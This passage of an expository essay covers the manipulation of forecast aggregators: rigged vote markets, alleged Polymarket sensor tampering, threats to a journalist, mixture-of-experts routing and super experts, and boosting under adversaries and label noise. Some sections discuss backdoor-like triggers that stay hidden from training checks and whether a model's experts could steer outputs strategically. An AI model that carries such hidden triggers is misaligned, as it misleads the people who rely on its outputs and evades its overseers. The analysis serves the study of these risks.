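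The two sides rarely cancel exactly. If two traders are equally risk-averse, each one's marginal cost of effort in equilibrium is proportional to the gap between its belief and the price. For example, if one trader puts the chance of success at 0.4 and the other at 0.1, the price is about 0.21. The optimist's gap is 0.19 and the pessimist's is 0.11, so the optimist works harder for success than the pessimist works against it, and the project becomes somewhat more likely to succeed. When the price is above 0.5, the pessimist works harder. The company therefore learns about the project from a market that also changes the project's chances. Ottaviani and Sørensen leave it to others to measure how large this effect is in practice.

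Some markets pay out according to a vote, and the voters may also be traders. *Trading On A Rigged Game*, by Chakraborty and Das, models such a market with two people, Alice and Bob, who each have private information, for instance about whether a course instructor is good. Alice trades first, then Bob, and afterwards each votes 0 or 1. The contract pays the average vote. The price starts at 0.5, and under one common design each trader earns the improvement in log score that their trade produces.

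If Alice raises the price, she profits from a high average vote and will vote 1, as Bob can infer. If she raises it to 0.8 or less, Bob does best by pushing it to 1 and voting 1 himself, whatever he thinks of the instructor. If she raises it above 0.8, that leaves him too little profit, and he does better by moving the price back to 0.5 and voting 0. Alice therefore stops at 0.8, which gives her 68% of the joint profit and Bob 32%. The final price predicts the vote perfectly, but Bob's information affects neither the price nor the vote.

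The result changes if Bob is likely enough to stay out of the market, because the model assumes that he votes honestly when he doesn't trade. Alice then has to forecast his vote instead of arranging it, so her price reflects what she expects. For this to happen, the chance that he stays out has to reach 83% in one of Chakraborty and Das's examples and 96% in another.

Groups have tried something similar in practice. Replication Markets, a project that forecast whether scientific findings would hold up, awarded some prizes by comparing participants' answers with an estimate built from those same answers. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* reports that the project's organisers found a coordinated "attack" that accounted for about a third of the surveys in one round. The organisers said some prizes would have gone to different people, though fewer than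 they had feared.

### Changing the record instead of the event

A weather forecast is scored against a thermometer reading, so anyone who can tamper with the thermometer can change the score. In April 2026, users of Polymarket, a large online prediction market, twice won bets on unexpected jumps in the temperature in Paris. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, report that the national weather service filed a complaint about tampering with its equipment at Charles de Gaulle Airport. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that betting on each contract was more than double the usual volume. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader made thousands of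 dollars. The police were still investigating at the time of these reports, so the tampering had not been proved.

A month earlier, bettors had pressured a journalist. On March 10, 2026, during the war with Iran, Emanuel Fabian of The Times of Israel reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh. People had bet more than \$14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under the contract's rules an intercepted missile didn't count. Fabian (2026) describes what followed in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*. Strangers asked him to change his report to say that only fragments had landed. Someone circulated a forged email in which he agreed. An acquaintance of another journalist offered that journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian. One man, who said Fabian was about to cost the bettors \$900,000,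 threatened his life and mentioned details about his family.

Fabian went to the police and left the report as it was, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the threats frightened him enough to consider revising it. Polymarket condemned the harassment and said it had banned the accounts involved. The missile had already landed, so these bettors needed to change only what a source said about it, which may be much easier than changing the event itself. A market that relies on a few reporters or a single sensor is an obvious target for this kind of manipulation.

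Insider trading is a different offence from tampering with the outcome. Fabian mentions an Israeli reservist and a civilian whom prosecutors indicted in February 2026 for using classified information to bet ahead of the June 2025 war with Iran. If the charges are true, they profited from knowing about the war without starting it, and their bets would have moved the price towards the truth at the expense of whoever took the other side. Someone who heats a thermometer to win a bet on the temperature also bets accurately, but only because they made the official reading wrong.

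Bayes' rule gives a member the same increase in weight for a correct forecast whether it had inside knowledge or fixed the result. To tell these cases apart, the aggregator's operator needs evidence from outside the forecasting record, such as who was near the sensor that evening.

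## Evidence from mixture-of-experts networks

Unlike the aggregators described so far, which keep one weight per member and apply it to every event, a mixture-of-experts network computes new weights for every input. Its members, called experts, are small neural networks, and another network, the gate or router, sets their weights. The gate and the experts learn together from the same data. The design is now standard in large language models, so researchers can measure how the weight is spread in working systems and remove individual experts to see what happens.

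### The original gate

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues introduced mixture-of-experts networks in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991). They wanted to stop subtasks from interfering with each other, since a single network tends to get worse at one subtask while training on another.

Each expert gives an answer to the input. The further its answer lies from the correct answer $y$, the lower the probability $p_i(y)$ that the expert counts as having given to $y$. If $w_i$ is the weight that the gate gives expert $i$ for this input, training minimises

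$$E=-\ln\sum_i w_i\,p_i(y),$$

which is the log loss of the combined forecast. The gate gives each expert a score $x_i$ and converts the scores into weights with $w_i=e^{x_i}/\sum_j e^{x_j}$. Gradient descent, the usual training method, then changes each score in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount proportional to

$$-\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_i}=h_i-w_i.$$

Here $h_i$ is the posterior weight that Bayes' rule would give the expert after seeing the correct answer $y$. An expert therefore gains weight when it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the weighted average did, just as a trader gains wealth.

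The gate moves only part of the way to the Bayesian weight. In the first rain example, Bayes' rule raised A's weight from 0.5 to 0.62. With a learning rate of 0.1, the gate would raise it to about 0.506.

The gate does the same kind of reweighting as a market, but its scores depend on the input, so credit earned on one kind of input mostly affects similar inputs. Suppose one forecaster always gives the actual weather a probability of 0.9 in coastal towns and 0.5 inland, another does the reverse, and 60% of forecasts are for the coast. In a market, the coastal forecaster outscores the other by an average of 0.12 nats per forecast and typically has nearly all the weight after 200 forecasts, at which point the combined forecast has an average log loss of 0.34. A gate that sees which town each forecast is for can learn to use the coastal forecaster on the coast and the other one inland, which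 reduces the loss to 0.11.

Even on inputs that the gate can't tell apart, the most accurate expert doesn't necessarily get all the weight. If the experts are the earlier pair of members, with forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8, and the true chance of rain is 0.7, the gate settles at half the weight on each, because there the average of $h_i$ equals $w_i$ and the steps cancel out. Unlike Bayes' rule, gradient descent moves the weights toward the combination with the lowest loss.

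How much each expert learns also depends on $h_i$. Suppose two experts have equal gate weights and their answers miss by 1 and 3. Their posterior shares are 0.98 and 0.02, so the closer expert learns about 18 times as much from the case, even though its error is smaller. So an expert that is slightly better on one kind of input improves faster on it.

Jacobs and colleagues tested the network on recordings of four vowels by 75 speakers. Mixtures of four or eight very simple experts classified 90% of test cases correctly, as did ordinary networks of similar size, but the mixtures needed only about half as many passes through the training data. Typically, one expert learned to separate one pair of similar vowels, and one or two others learned to separate the second pair. In every simulation, the gate gave all but two or three experts a weight of practically zero on every input.

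### Favoured experts train more

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) reduced the computation enough to make the design practical for networks with thousands of experts. Its gate keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring experts for each input and sets the other weights to zero, so the network runs only those $k$.

Language models now do this in most of their layers. A model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called its hidden state. In each of these layers, a router uses the hidden state to score the experts, sends it to the few with the highest scores, and adds their weighted outputs to it. Li (2026) reports in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* that Kimi K2 has 384 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, while GPT-OSS-120B has 128 and uses four.

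Shazeer and colleagues found that the gate tended to settle on the same few experts for every input. They explain that this imbalance reinforces itself, because favoured experts train faster and the gate then selects them even more. In a network with 256 experts, four of them active per word, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load, or about 28% of all words.

Much of this concentration comes from an early advantage in training, although it resembles market selection. A market scores every trader in every round, however poor the trader is, whereas an expert that the router doesn't select for a token gets no score and no training from it. The expert selected most often is more accurate by the end of training, but a rarely selected one might have been equally accurate with the same training.

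The gate's own gradient adds to the head start. Suppose C and D give identical answers, D has a weight of 0.6, C has 0.1 and a third expert has the rest. The twins give the correct answer a probability of 0.8, and the third expert gives it 0.5. D's posterior share is then 0.676, which is 0.076 above its weight, and C's is 0.113, which is only 0.013 above its weight. D's score therefore rises six times as much as C's. Bayes' rule would have kept the twins at 6 to 1, but plain gradient descent increases D's lead even though D is no more accurate. (Many training methods rescale each step, which could weaken this effect.)

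Shazeer and colleagues also found evidence that the concentration was inefficient. When they added penalties for uneven use, the busiest expert's load fell to 1.14 times the average and the model's perplexity fell from 39.8 to 35.6. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss, so this is an improvement of 0.11 nats per word. If the gate had picked the only good experts, forcing it to use the others should have made the forecasts worse. Without the penalties, the 256-expert network did no better than a balanced 32-expert network, which had a perplexity of 39.7.

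### Balancing the load and what it costs

Engineers also want balance because they spread experts across many processors, and an overloaded expert makes the others wait. The most common remedy is a balancing loss. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives the usual form as

$$L_{\text{aux}}=n\sum_{i=1}^n f_i P_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it. If each token goes to one expert, this equals 1 when the load is even and $n$ when one expert gets everything. Training minimises the prediction loss plus $\lambda$ times this penalty. A larger $\lambda$ evens out the load but can make predictions worse, because it pushes tokens away from the experts that handle them best.

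A cruder method caps the number of tokens each expert accepts per batch. A token that arrives after an expert is full gets no output from it. Another method lets each expert pick a fixed number of tokens, which balances the load perfectly. But in a model that predicts the next token, an expert's choices can reveal information about later tokens. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculate that with nine layers of 16 experts, two of them active per token, these choices could leak about 50 bits per token, enough to identify the next one.

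Wang, Gao and colleagues proposed adding a bias $b_i$ to each expert's score when the router selects experts, without changing the prediction loss. After each batch, the method lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by a small fixed step and raises the bias of every underused one by the same amount. If an overloaded expert always scores 0.62 and an underused one 0.60, a step of 0.001 closes the gap after ten batches. The bias affects only the selection. The original score still sets the weight of each selected expert's output, so the router can select a weak expert without giving it much influence.

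In a one-billion-parameter model, the busiest expert received 72% more tokens than an even share with a balancing loss, but only 4% more with the bias rule. Perplexity was also slightly lower with the bias rule, falling from 9.56 to 9.50, or by 0.006 nats per token. A three-billion-parameter model improved by about the same amount.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used the rule to train a model with 671 billion parameters. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes layers with 256 routed experts, eight of them active per token, and one shared expert that processes every token. The load stayed even enough that training never had to drop a token. In a separate comparison on a model with about 229 billion parameters, the bias rule raised the score on a coding test from 40.2 to 46.3 but lowered it on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 68.3 to 67.2.

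How much balancing harms a model depends mostly on how many tokens the rule averages over. The DeepSeek researchers found that a small model had a validation loss of 2.258 when it had to use the experts evenly within each text, and 2.253 when it had to do so only across each batch of many texts. The loss was also 2.253 with the bias rule, so that rule's advantage seems to come from averaging over more tokens. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) explains that a small batch often contains text on a single subject, so balancing each small batch keeps experts from specialising in that subject. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) reports that balancing over the whole batch improved models of three sizes and let experts specialise, with many experts handling more than a fifth of the mathematical tokens.

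Too strict a rule therefore lost about 0.005 nats per token in DeepSeek's test, while having no rule lost about twenty times as much in Shazeer's, 0.11 nats per word. The models differ too much for this comparison to be exact.

These balancing rules have no counterpart in the market theorems. Fixed share also keeps every member's weight above a minimum, but accuracy otherwise determines the weights. A balancing rule caps an expert's share of the work regardless of how well the expert predicts. An ordinary network trained this way could not end up with one expert doing all the work, even if that expert were the best at every task.

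### How unequal the experts are

Two recent studies found evidence against the simple picture of separate experts for law, medicine and mathematics. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the weights that routers gave to experts in three models on MMLU questions, which they grouped into nine subject areas. In each layer, they looked for a "standing committee" of experts that ranked near the top in almost every subject. The table shows results for one early, one middle and one late layer of each model.

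| Model | Routed experts per layer | Committee size | Committee's share of router weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 3–4 | 61–71% |
| OLMoE | 64 | 2–3 | 30–44% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 3–5 | 51–67% |

The committee responded to question marks and to words such as "the" and "which", while technical terms went to various experts outside it. Blocking the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions.

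The measurements probably overstate how much the model relies on a few experts overall. The researchers read the router's weights at the last token of each question, and the end of a multiple-choice question can look much the same in every subject. A few experts can dominate at that position while the load over all tokens stays balanced. The researchers also didn't systematically test the effect of blocking an equal number of other experts.

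Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, offer an explanation for the committee. A router multiplies the hidden state by a fixed table of numbers, so tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores. Experts specialise in regions of the model's internal space, which need not match subjects people would recognise. Different models answering the same mathematics question had about 60% overlap in the experts they used, no more than when the questions were entirely different. A committee may reflect whatever most hidden states have in common, such as grammar.

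Their analysis also shows that a balancing loss trains the router to ignore any component shared by all hidden states, because that component pushes every token towards the same experts. They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, which uses a balancing loss, but not in Trinity-Mini, which uses a bias rule. The models also use different training methods, which may explain part of the difference.

### Removing a few experts

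An expert's share of the work is a poor guide to how much the model needs it. *Not All Experts are Equal* (2024) reports that removing two carefully chosen experts out of the eight in every layer of Mixtral 8x7B lowered its average test score by only about 2.9 points. Removing four lowered it by 7.1 points. *Efficient Expert Pruning for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2024) found that removing the experts that the router selects least often worked badly on most tests.

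Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found a tiny number of experts whose removal ruins a model. They identified these "super experts" by their extremely large outputs, and compared removing them with removing the same number of randomly chosen experts. The scores below are averages over several tests, and the reasoning models were tested on a different set from the others.

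| Model | Super experts | All experts | Original score | Without super experts | Without random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | 256 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, ordinary mode | 3 | 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning mode | 3 | 6,144 | 69.4 | 4.0 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 15,677 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

Without their super experts, both reasoning models scored zero on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. They produced repetitive text until they reached the maximum length.

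The super experts matter because they create an attention sink, which has little to do with mathematics. Each token in a language model divides its attention among earlier tokens, in shares that must add up to one. The model learns to put spare attention somewhere harmless when there is nothing useful to read, and the first token of the text becomes this sink. The super experts cause this by producing huge values when they process that token. In Qwen3, the largest output of a super expert was 744, while the tenth-largest output of any expert was about 12. After Su and colleagues removed the three super experts, the first token lost roughly 90% of the attention it had received, and every later calculation in the model got worse.

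The same experts filled this role in English, Chinese, code, legal documents and medical dialogue. They also stayed the same when Qwen's developers trained the base model further for conversation and reasoning. The researchers traced the effect in Qwen3 to three parameters, one in each super expert, and removing these was enough to make the model repeat itself.

### Whether an indispensable expert has control

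A super expert has little control if control means weight. The router gives it a very high score on the first token, but spreads scores much more evenly across experts on the rest. Five of DeepSeek-R1's ten super experts are shared experts, which process every token by design and so don't compete for weight.

Changing one expert's output can change nearly everything the model writes. In an average of probabilities, a member's weight limits how far it can move the result. But an expert's output is a list of numbers that can be arbitrarily large, so even an expert with a small weight can have a large effect. This resembles the trader in Kogan's market who moved prices with almost no wealth, except that the expert's effect reaches every later layer.

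None of this amounts to steering. A car can't run without its fuel pump, but the pump doesn't control where the car goes. Language models of this kind read from left to right, so the hidden state of the first token contains nothing about the rest of the text, and a super expert's output there can't depend on the question that follows. To steer an answer, an expert would have to change its output with the question in a way that favours some end. Su and colleagues found that the output is nearly constant and that all questions need it.

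A standing committee is a better candidate, because its experts respond to the text and receive most of the weight at the positions the researchers measured. Blocking these experts shows that the model depends on them, but it would depend just as much on experts that handled grammar faithfully. Wang, Xu and colleagues warn that an attacker could tamper with the experts a model relies on most, but those experts would then serve the attacker's goals rather than their own.

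### Where the comparison with a market fails

Each trader tries to increase its own wealth, while all the experts in a network learn from one shared loss. The member with 90% of the weight and a belief of 0.8 did best for its own weight by reporting 0.675 when the others reported 0.5. If training instead adjusted that member to reduce the combined forecast's loss, it would report 0.833, which still differs from its belief but corrects for the others' error and brings the combined forecast to exactly 0.8.

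If an expert's output attracted more tokens to that expert but made the model's predictions worse, gradient descent would tend to remove that output. This protection is incomplete. Shazeer and colleagues observed a concentration of tokens on a few experts that made predictions worse, and training alone didn't undo it. But this happened because some experts got more training than others, and it didn't require any expert to prefer being chosen.

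Experts inside a language model also don't make forecasts. Only the end of the network produces probabilities for the next token, so nobody can score an expert on its own record. If expert $i$ outputs the vector $v_i$ and $\bar v=\sum_j w_jv_j$ is the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs, the gradient for its score in a modern layer is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}=-w_i\,\nabla L\cdot(v_i-\bar v),$$

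where $\nabla L$ describes how the model's loss $L$ changes with the layer's output. The router raises an expert's score if shifting the output towards that expert would reduce the loss. This rewards usefulness alongside the other selected experts, which is different from being right. Jacobs and colleagues had avoided adding outputs together for this reason. They noted that each expert then learns to cancel the errors left by the rest, so the experts cooperate and many take part in every case.

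The experts also have nothing like wealth, because the router computes new weights for each token, and an expert that did badly on the last token loses nothing on the next. During training, the router's parameters hold something like a reputation for each expert, but it is specific to kinds of input rather than overall. Developers normally freeze all the parameters after training. This removes the distortion budget entirely, because the budget relies on every bad forecast shifting weight to a better member. In a frozen network, an expert that gave harmful outputs on some unusual kind of input would keep its weight on that input however often it did so.

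This makes a trained network less protected than a market, but an expert is also poorly equipped to exploit that. In DeepSeek-V3, each routed expert has about 44 million of the model's 671 billion parameters. It processes one token at a time and stores nothing between tokens, so information about earlier tokens reaches it only through the hidden state. Eight routed experts in each of 58 layers contribute to every token. If training did produce a model with aims of its own, which is the concern in work on learned optimisation, those aims would more plausibly be spread over many experts and the attention between them than contained in one expert. The strategic member would then be the whole model, including the router.

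### What could carry over

Alchian's point about the race does carry over locally. The router gives more weight to whichever available experts help most on a given kind of input, even if all of them are bad at it. An expert with almost no weight also has trouble recovering, as a ruined trader does. But a trader who still has a millionth of the wealth gains on its rivals at the full rate if it forecasts better, whereas the gate's gradient is proportional to the expert's weight. A weight of a millionth therefore barely changes, and under top-$k$ routing it doesn't change at all. The idle experts in the vowel experiment were probably stuck in this way.

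The theorems about which member ends up with all the weight don't transfer to mixture-of-experts networks. They require members whose forecasts can be scored separately and whose weights build up over time, and balancing rules prevent one expert from taking all the weight anyway. The removal studies by Su and colleagues and by Wang, Xu and colleagues report no expert that acts strategically, but they measured how much a model depends on its experts, not what the experts' outputs favour. To find a strategic expert, researchers would need to show that an expert's output serves some consistent end while increasing the model's loss, and that the expert keeps its weight anyway.

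The comparison would be much closer for a system that sends each question to one of several complete language models and adjusts its choices according to how well they do. Each model would give answers that can be scored and would build up a track record, and different companies could have trained the models for different purposes. The earlier results on hearing from one member at a time would then apply directly. If users' ratings served as the score, a model could also gain traffic by pleasing users instead of being right, which is the same problem as in the example of the committee that rules on the ceasefire.

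## Evidence from boosting

Boosting trains its members one after another, and each new member concentrates on the cases that earlier ones got wrong. Freund and Schapire introduce it with their gambler, who now wants a computer program that picks winners. His most successful friend can't explain his whole strategy but, when shown a particular set of races, can offer a rule of thumb, such as betting on the horse that has recently won most often. The gambler has to decide which races to show the friend next and how to combine the rules.

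### How AdaBoost works

AdaBoost, Freund and Schapire's algorithm, starts with a set of examples whose correct labels it knows, all with equal weight. Each round has four steps:

1. Call the weak learner, a method that only needs to do slightly better than guessing, and get back a rule that fits the weighted examples.
2. Add up the weights of the examples that the rule gets wrong. The total is the rule's error, $e$.
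3. Give the rule a vote weight of $a=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$.
4. Multiply the weight of each example the rule got wrong by $\exp(a)$ and the weight of each one it got right by $\exp(-a)$, then rescale the weights to sum to one.

After the last round, the rules vote on each new input, and the answer with the larger total vote weight wins. Mohri's *Foundations of Machine Learning* includes a factor of one half in the vote weight. Freund and Schapire leave it out, which doubles every vote but doesn't change the result.

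| Error of the rule | Vote weight |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 |
| 0.01 | 2.30 |

One rule with an error of 0.01 outvotes five rules that each have an error of 0.3, with a total vote weight of 2.30 to 2.12. If the six rules made their mistakes independently and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the single rule was right would be only 1.43 to 1. As a rule's error approaches zero, its vote weight grows without limit, so a rule with no errors would outvote all the others on every input.

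### Why success does not build on itself

Suppose the first rule gets three of ten examples wrong, so its error is 0.3. After the update, each of those three examples has a weight of 1/6 and each of the other seven has a weight of 1/14. The three now make up half the total weight, so the first rule's error on the reweighted examples is one half. Freund and Schapire show that this happens after every round, whatever the rule's error was.

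In a market, a trader who forecasts well has more money for the next bet, even if the next event is just like the last. AdaBoost instead gives a successful rule its votes once, then shifts weight towards the examples that the rule got wrong. If the weak learner returned the same rule in the next round, the rule's weighted error would be one half and it would get no further votes. It could get more votes only after other rules had shifted the weights back towards examples that it gets right.

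The updates look similar because AdaBoost grew out of Hedge, but AdaBoost puts the multiplicative weights on the examples instead of the members. Freund and Schapire call this a "dual" relationship. It amounts to a game in which one player chooses an example, the other chooses a rule, and the second player wins if the rule is right about the example. AdaBoost takes the first player's role, so an example gains weight when the rules get it wrong, much as a trader gains wealth by forecasting well.

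Suppose that for every weighting of the examples, some rule is right on at least 60% of the weight. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that one fixed mixture of rules gives at least 60% of its vote to the right answer on every example, so a majority vote makes no mistakes on the sample. AdaBoost finds its combination by repeatedly playing a game in which one player weights the examples and the other picks a rule. *A Theory of Multiclass Boosting* (2011) extends the approach to problems with more than two labels. In its framework, the most efficient booster is the optimal strategy in a two-player game.

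### When an adversary supplies the rules

AdaBoost's main guarantee concerns its error on the training examples. Let $m_i$ be the total vote weight for the right answer on example $i$ minus the total for the wrong one. Multiplying out the updates shows that the average of $\exp(-m_i)$ over all examples equals the product of the rescaling factors, which are $2\sqrt{e_t(1-e_t)}$ for a rule with error $e_t$. Every example that the final vote gets wrong contributes at least 1 to that average. The share of examples it gets wrong therefore can't exceed the product. If every rule has an edge of at least $g$ over guessing, so that its error is at most $\tfrac12-g$, then after $T$ rounds

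$$\text{training error}\;\le\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}2\sqrt{e_t(1-e_t)}\;\le\;\exp(-2g^2T).$$

With 1,000 examples and an edge of 0.2, the bound falls below one in a thousand after 87 rounds, so the vote gets every example right. With an edge of 0.1, this takes 346 rounds.

Freund and Schapire describe the source of the rules as "an unspecified oracle", and the proof uses only the rules' errors, not the reasons for them. The bound therefore holds even if the source is hostile, provided each rule keeps its edge over random guessing.

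Suppose D supplies every rule and wants the final vote to be wrong about one of the 1,000 examples. D's rules always have an error of exactly 0.3. Each time D gets its target wrong, the target's weight rises by a factor of 5/3. D can do this for twelve rounds in a row. By then the target has 46% of the total weight, so another mistake on it would push D's error above the promised 0.3. Over a long run, D can be wrong about the target in only about 40% of rounds, which isn't enough to win the vote.

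Breaking the promise doesn't help D much. AdaBoost gives a rule with an error of 0.5 a vote weight of zero. If the error is 0.7, the weight is negative, so AdaBoost reverses the rule's answers and benefits as much as it would from a rule with an error of 0.3. No factor in the product is greater than 1, so a bad rule can't raise the bound, although D can waste rounds that a better rule could have used.

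Under Bayes' rule, the limit on D's distortion depended on an honest member with comparable information. AdaBoost can limit the distortion without one, because it can repeatedly query D on the examples D has the most incentive to get wrong.

### Inputs unlike the training data

D can still behave differently on inputs outside AdaBoost's training examples. Suppose all of D's rules are accurate on the training examples but give the wrong answer whenever an input contains some unusual mark. If no training example has the mark, this behavior affects neither D's training error nor its vote weights, but all of D's votes go to the wrong answer on a marked input.

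Freund and Schapire recommend restricting the weak learner to simple rules and limiting the number of rounds, or choosing that number by testing on examples held back from training. A rule that can make only one test of an input can hardly contain a hidden exception. But the usual guarantees about error on new inputs assume that those inputs come from the same source as the training data, and they limit only the average error. If one input in 10,000 has the mark, D's trick adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the error, which no ordinary test would detect.

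The weights normally stay fixed after training, as in a frozen mixture-of-experts network, so D keeps its voting weight even after someone discovers the trick.

### Wrong labels

Someone who can change the labels can influence AdaBoost without supplying any rules. Suppose one of the 1,000 labels is wrong and honest rules, each with an error of 0.3, keep giving the true answer for that example. AdaBoost counts each of those answers as a mistake, so after eleven rounds the mislabelled example has 28% of the total weight. The same reweighting that stopped D from ignoring an example therefore pushes honest rules to fit the wrong label.

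AdaBoost in effect minimises the average of $\exp(-m_i)$, where $m_i$ is the vote's margin on example $i$, so a vote that is wrong by a margin of 3 counts about 20 times as much as a tie. *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010) covers AdaBoost and a broad class of boosters that minimise other convex functions of the margin. It proves that for each such booster, and any rate of random label errors above zero and below one half, there is a small data set that the booster learns perfectly with clean labels, but on which it gets half the examples wrong once the errors are added.

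The data set has four examples, all with positive labels. A simple rule classifies them all correctly, one of them by a large margin. When noise flips that example's label in some copies of the data, the confident vote incurs a very large loss, so the booster moves towards a less confident combination. A second example shifts this combination so far in one direction that it misclassifies the other two. Neither early stopping nor a preset limit on total vote weight prevents this. In a related experiment with 10% of the labels flipped, AdaBoost had an average error of 33% on its training data.

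Researchers disagree about the cause. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, blame the use of a single weighted vote for all inputs, not the convex function or the boosting procedure. Their own booster can let each rule vote on only some of the inputs, much as a gate does. It learns the best possible predictor on Long and Servedio's data at any noise level below one half when it builds decision trees this way, but it can fail as badly as other boosters when it builds a single weighted vote. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) instead gives up convexity, and reports experiments that support one non-convex method, BrownBoost.

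In *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025) compared nine boosters on eight small data sets, including records of credit applications and diabetes tests. They flipped labels either at random or adversarially. For the adversarial flips, they chose the examples that a reference classifier got right by the largest margins. The table shows how many percentage points the flips added to the average error of four of the methods. Their own method, RMBoost, limits every margin so that no single example can have an unlimited effect.

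| Method | Average rank with clean labels | 10% random | 20% random | 10% adversarial | 20% adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 2.4 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 16.4 |
| BrownBoost | 5.5 | 2.7 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| RMBoost | 3.3 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 10.8 |
| XGBoost with quadratic loss | 6.0 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 9.4 |

AdaBoost was the most accurate of the four methods with clean labels but lost the most accuracy when labels were wrong. Adversarially corrupting 10% of the labels hurt it about as much as randomly corrupting 20%. On the diabetes data, 20% adversarial labels raised its error from 27% to 46%, nearly the 50% expected from random guessing.

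Most practical boosting now uses gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier trees. In *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise*, Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues (2024) found these models fairly robust to label noise if training stops early. They gave wrong labels to 10% of the examples in one data set and tracked the model's predictions for those examples. At first it mostly predicted the true label. It became as likely to predict the wrong label as the true one after about 95 rounds when the wrong labels were random, and after about 60 when the noise always confused particular pairs of classes. They ran each experiment only once. *ITBoost* (2026) still describes sharp and sometimes catastrophic losses from label noise, and proposes giving each example a trust score. The two accounts are compatible, since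 the damage grows with the number of rounds.

### Selecting one member or combining several

AdaBoost keeps many rules because their combined vote can be right even when each rule is often wrong. Bayesian model averaging treats the same rules as competing hypotheses and eventually selects one. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls this method "soft model selection". Its weights express uncertainty about which single hypothesis produced all the data, and that uncertainty shrinks as data arrive.

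Minka's example has three overlapping circles. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them, and each circle is a hypothesis that every point inside it is an "o". An equal vote of the three classifies every point correctly. Bayesian averaging moves its weight to the circle that fits slightly better than the others, so its predictions get worse as it sees more data. Minka points out that this would happen even if the circles' error rates were 20% and 19.99%.

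The rates are so close that chance determines which of the two circles the aggregator favours for a long time, as it did with the two equally wrong members forecasting a fair coin. If each of the two circles gives its own answer a probability of 0.8, the difference in accuracy outweighs chance only after about 40 million points. Throughout, the aggregator gets about a fifth of the points wrong, whereas an equal vote of the three circles would get none wrong. The misspecified Bayesian that lost its wealth to a learner had the same weakness.

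Stacking fits each model on part of the data, tests it on the rest, and chooses the weights that would have made the combined predictions most accurate. Clarke, in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*, notes that Bayesian averaging never does worse than stacking when the true model is among the candidates, and often does better. Stacking can do better when the true model is missing.

Minka adds that a Bayesian can combine models too, by treating blends of them as hypotheses. In the earlier pool, where the forecasts were 0.6 and 0.8 and the true chance of rain was 0.7, Bayes' rule slowly moved all the weight to the member at 0.6. If a third member always reports the average of the other two, all the weight moves to that member instead, and the combined forecast becomes 0.7.

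AdaBoost's vote weights also have a Bayesian interpretation. Freund and Schapire show that if the rules err independently, the best way to combine their answers is to weight each rule by $\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$, which is twice the vote weight above. This approach allows all the rules to be partly informative, whereas Bayesian averaging assumes that only one is true.

A blend can offset a steady distortion by D if another member errs in the opposite direction, but it can't guard against a single lie after a long accurate record. The same is true of very small Kelly bets.

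### Equal weights

Estimated weights often fail to beat a plain average, a problem economists call the forecast combination puzzle. Ren and Wang (2025), in *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?*, describe it in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, where equal weights have worked consistently well across variables and time horizons. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) notes that institutions usually combine survey forecasts with equal weights, and that this method is hard to beat.

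This happens largely because weights are difficult to estimate and the possible gain is small. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.2. An equal average has an error variance of 0.610, and the best weights, 0.59 and 0.41, reduce it only to 0.590. If the aggregator estimates the weights from 20 past forecasts, they are typically off by about 0.1, which gives a variance of about 0.62. Estimated weights perform as well as equal weights after roughly 30 forecasts, which is more than seven years of a quarterly survey. Estimating weights is harder in real surveys because forecasters' errors are correlated and people join and leave.

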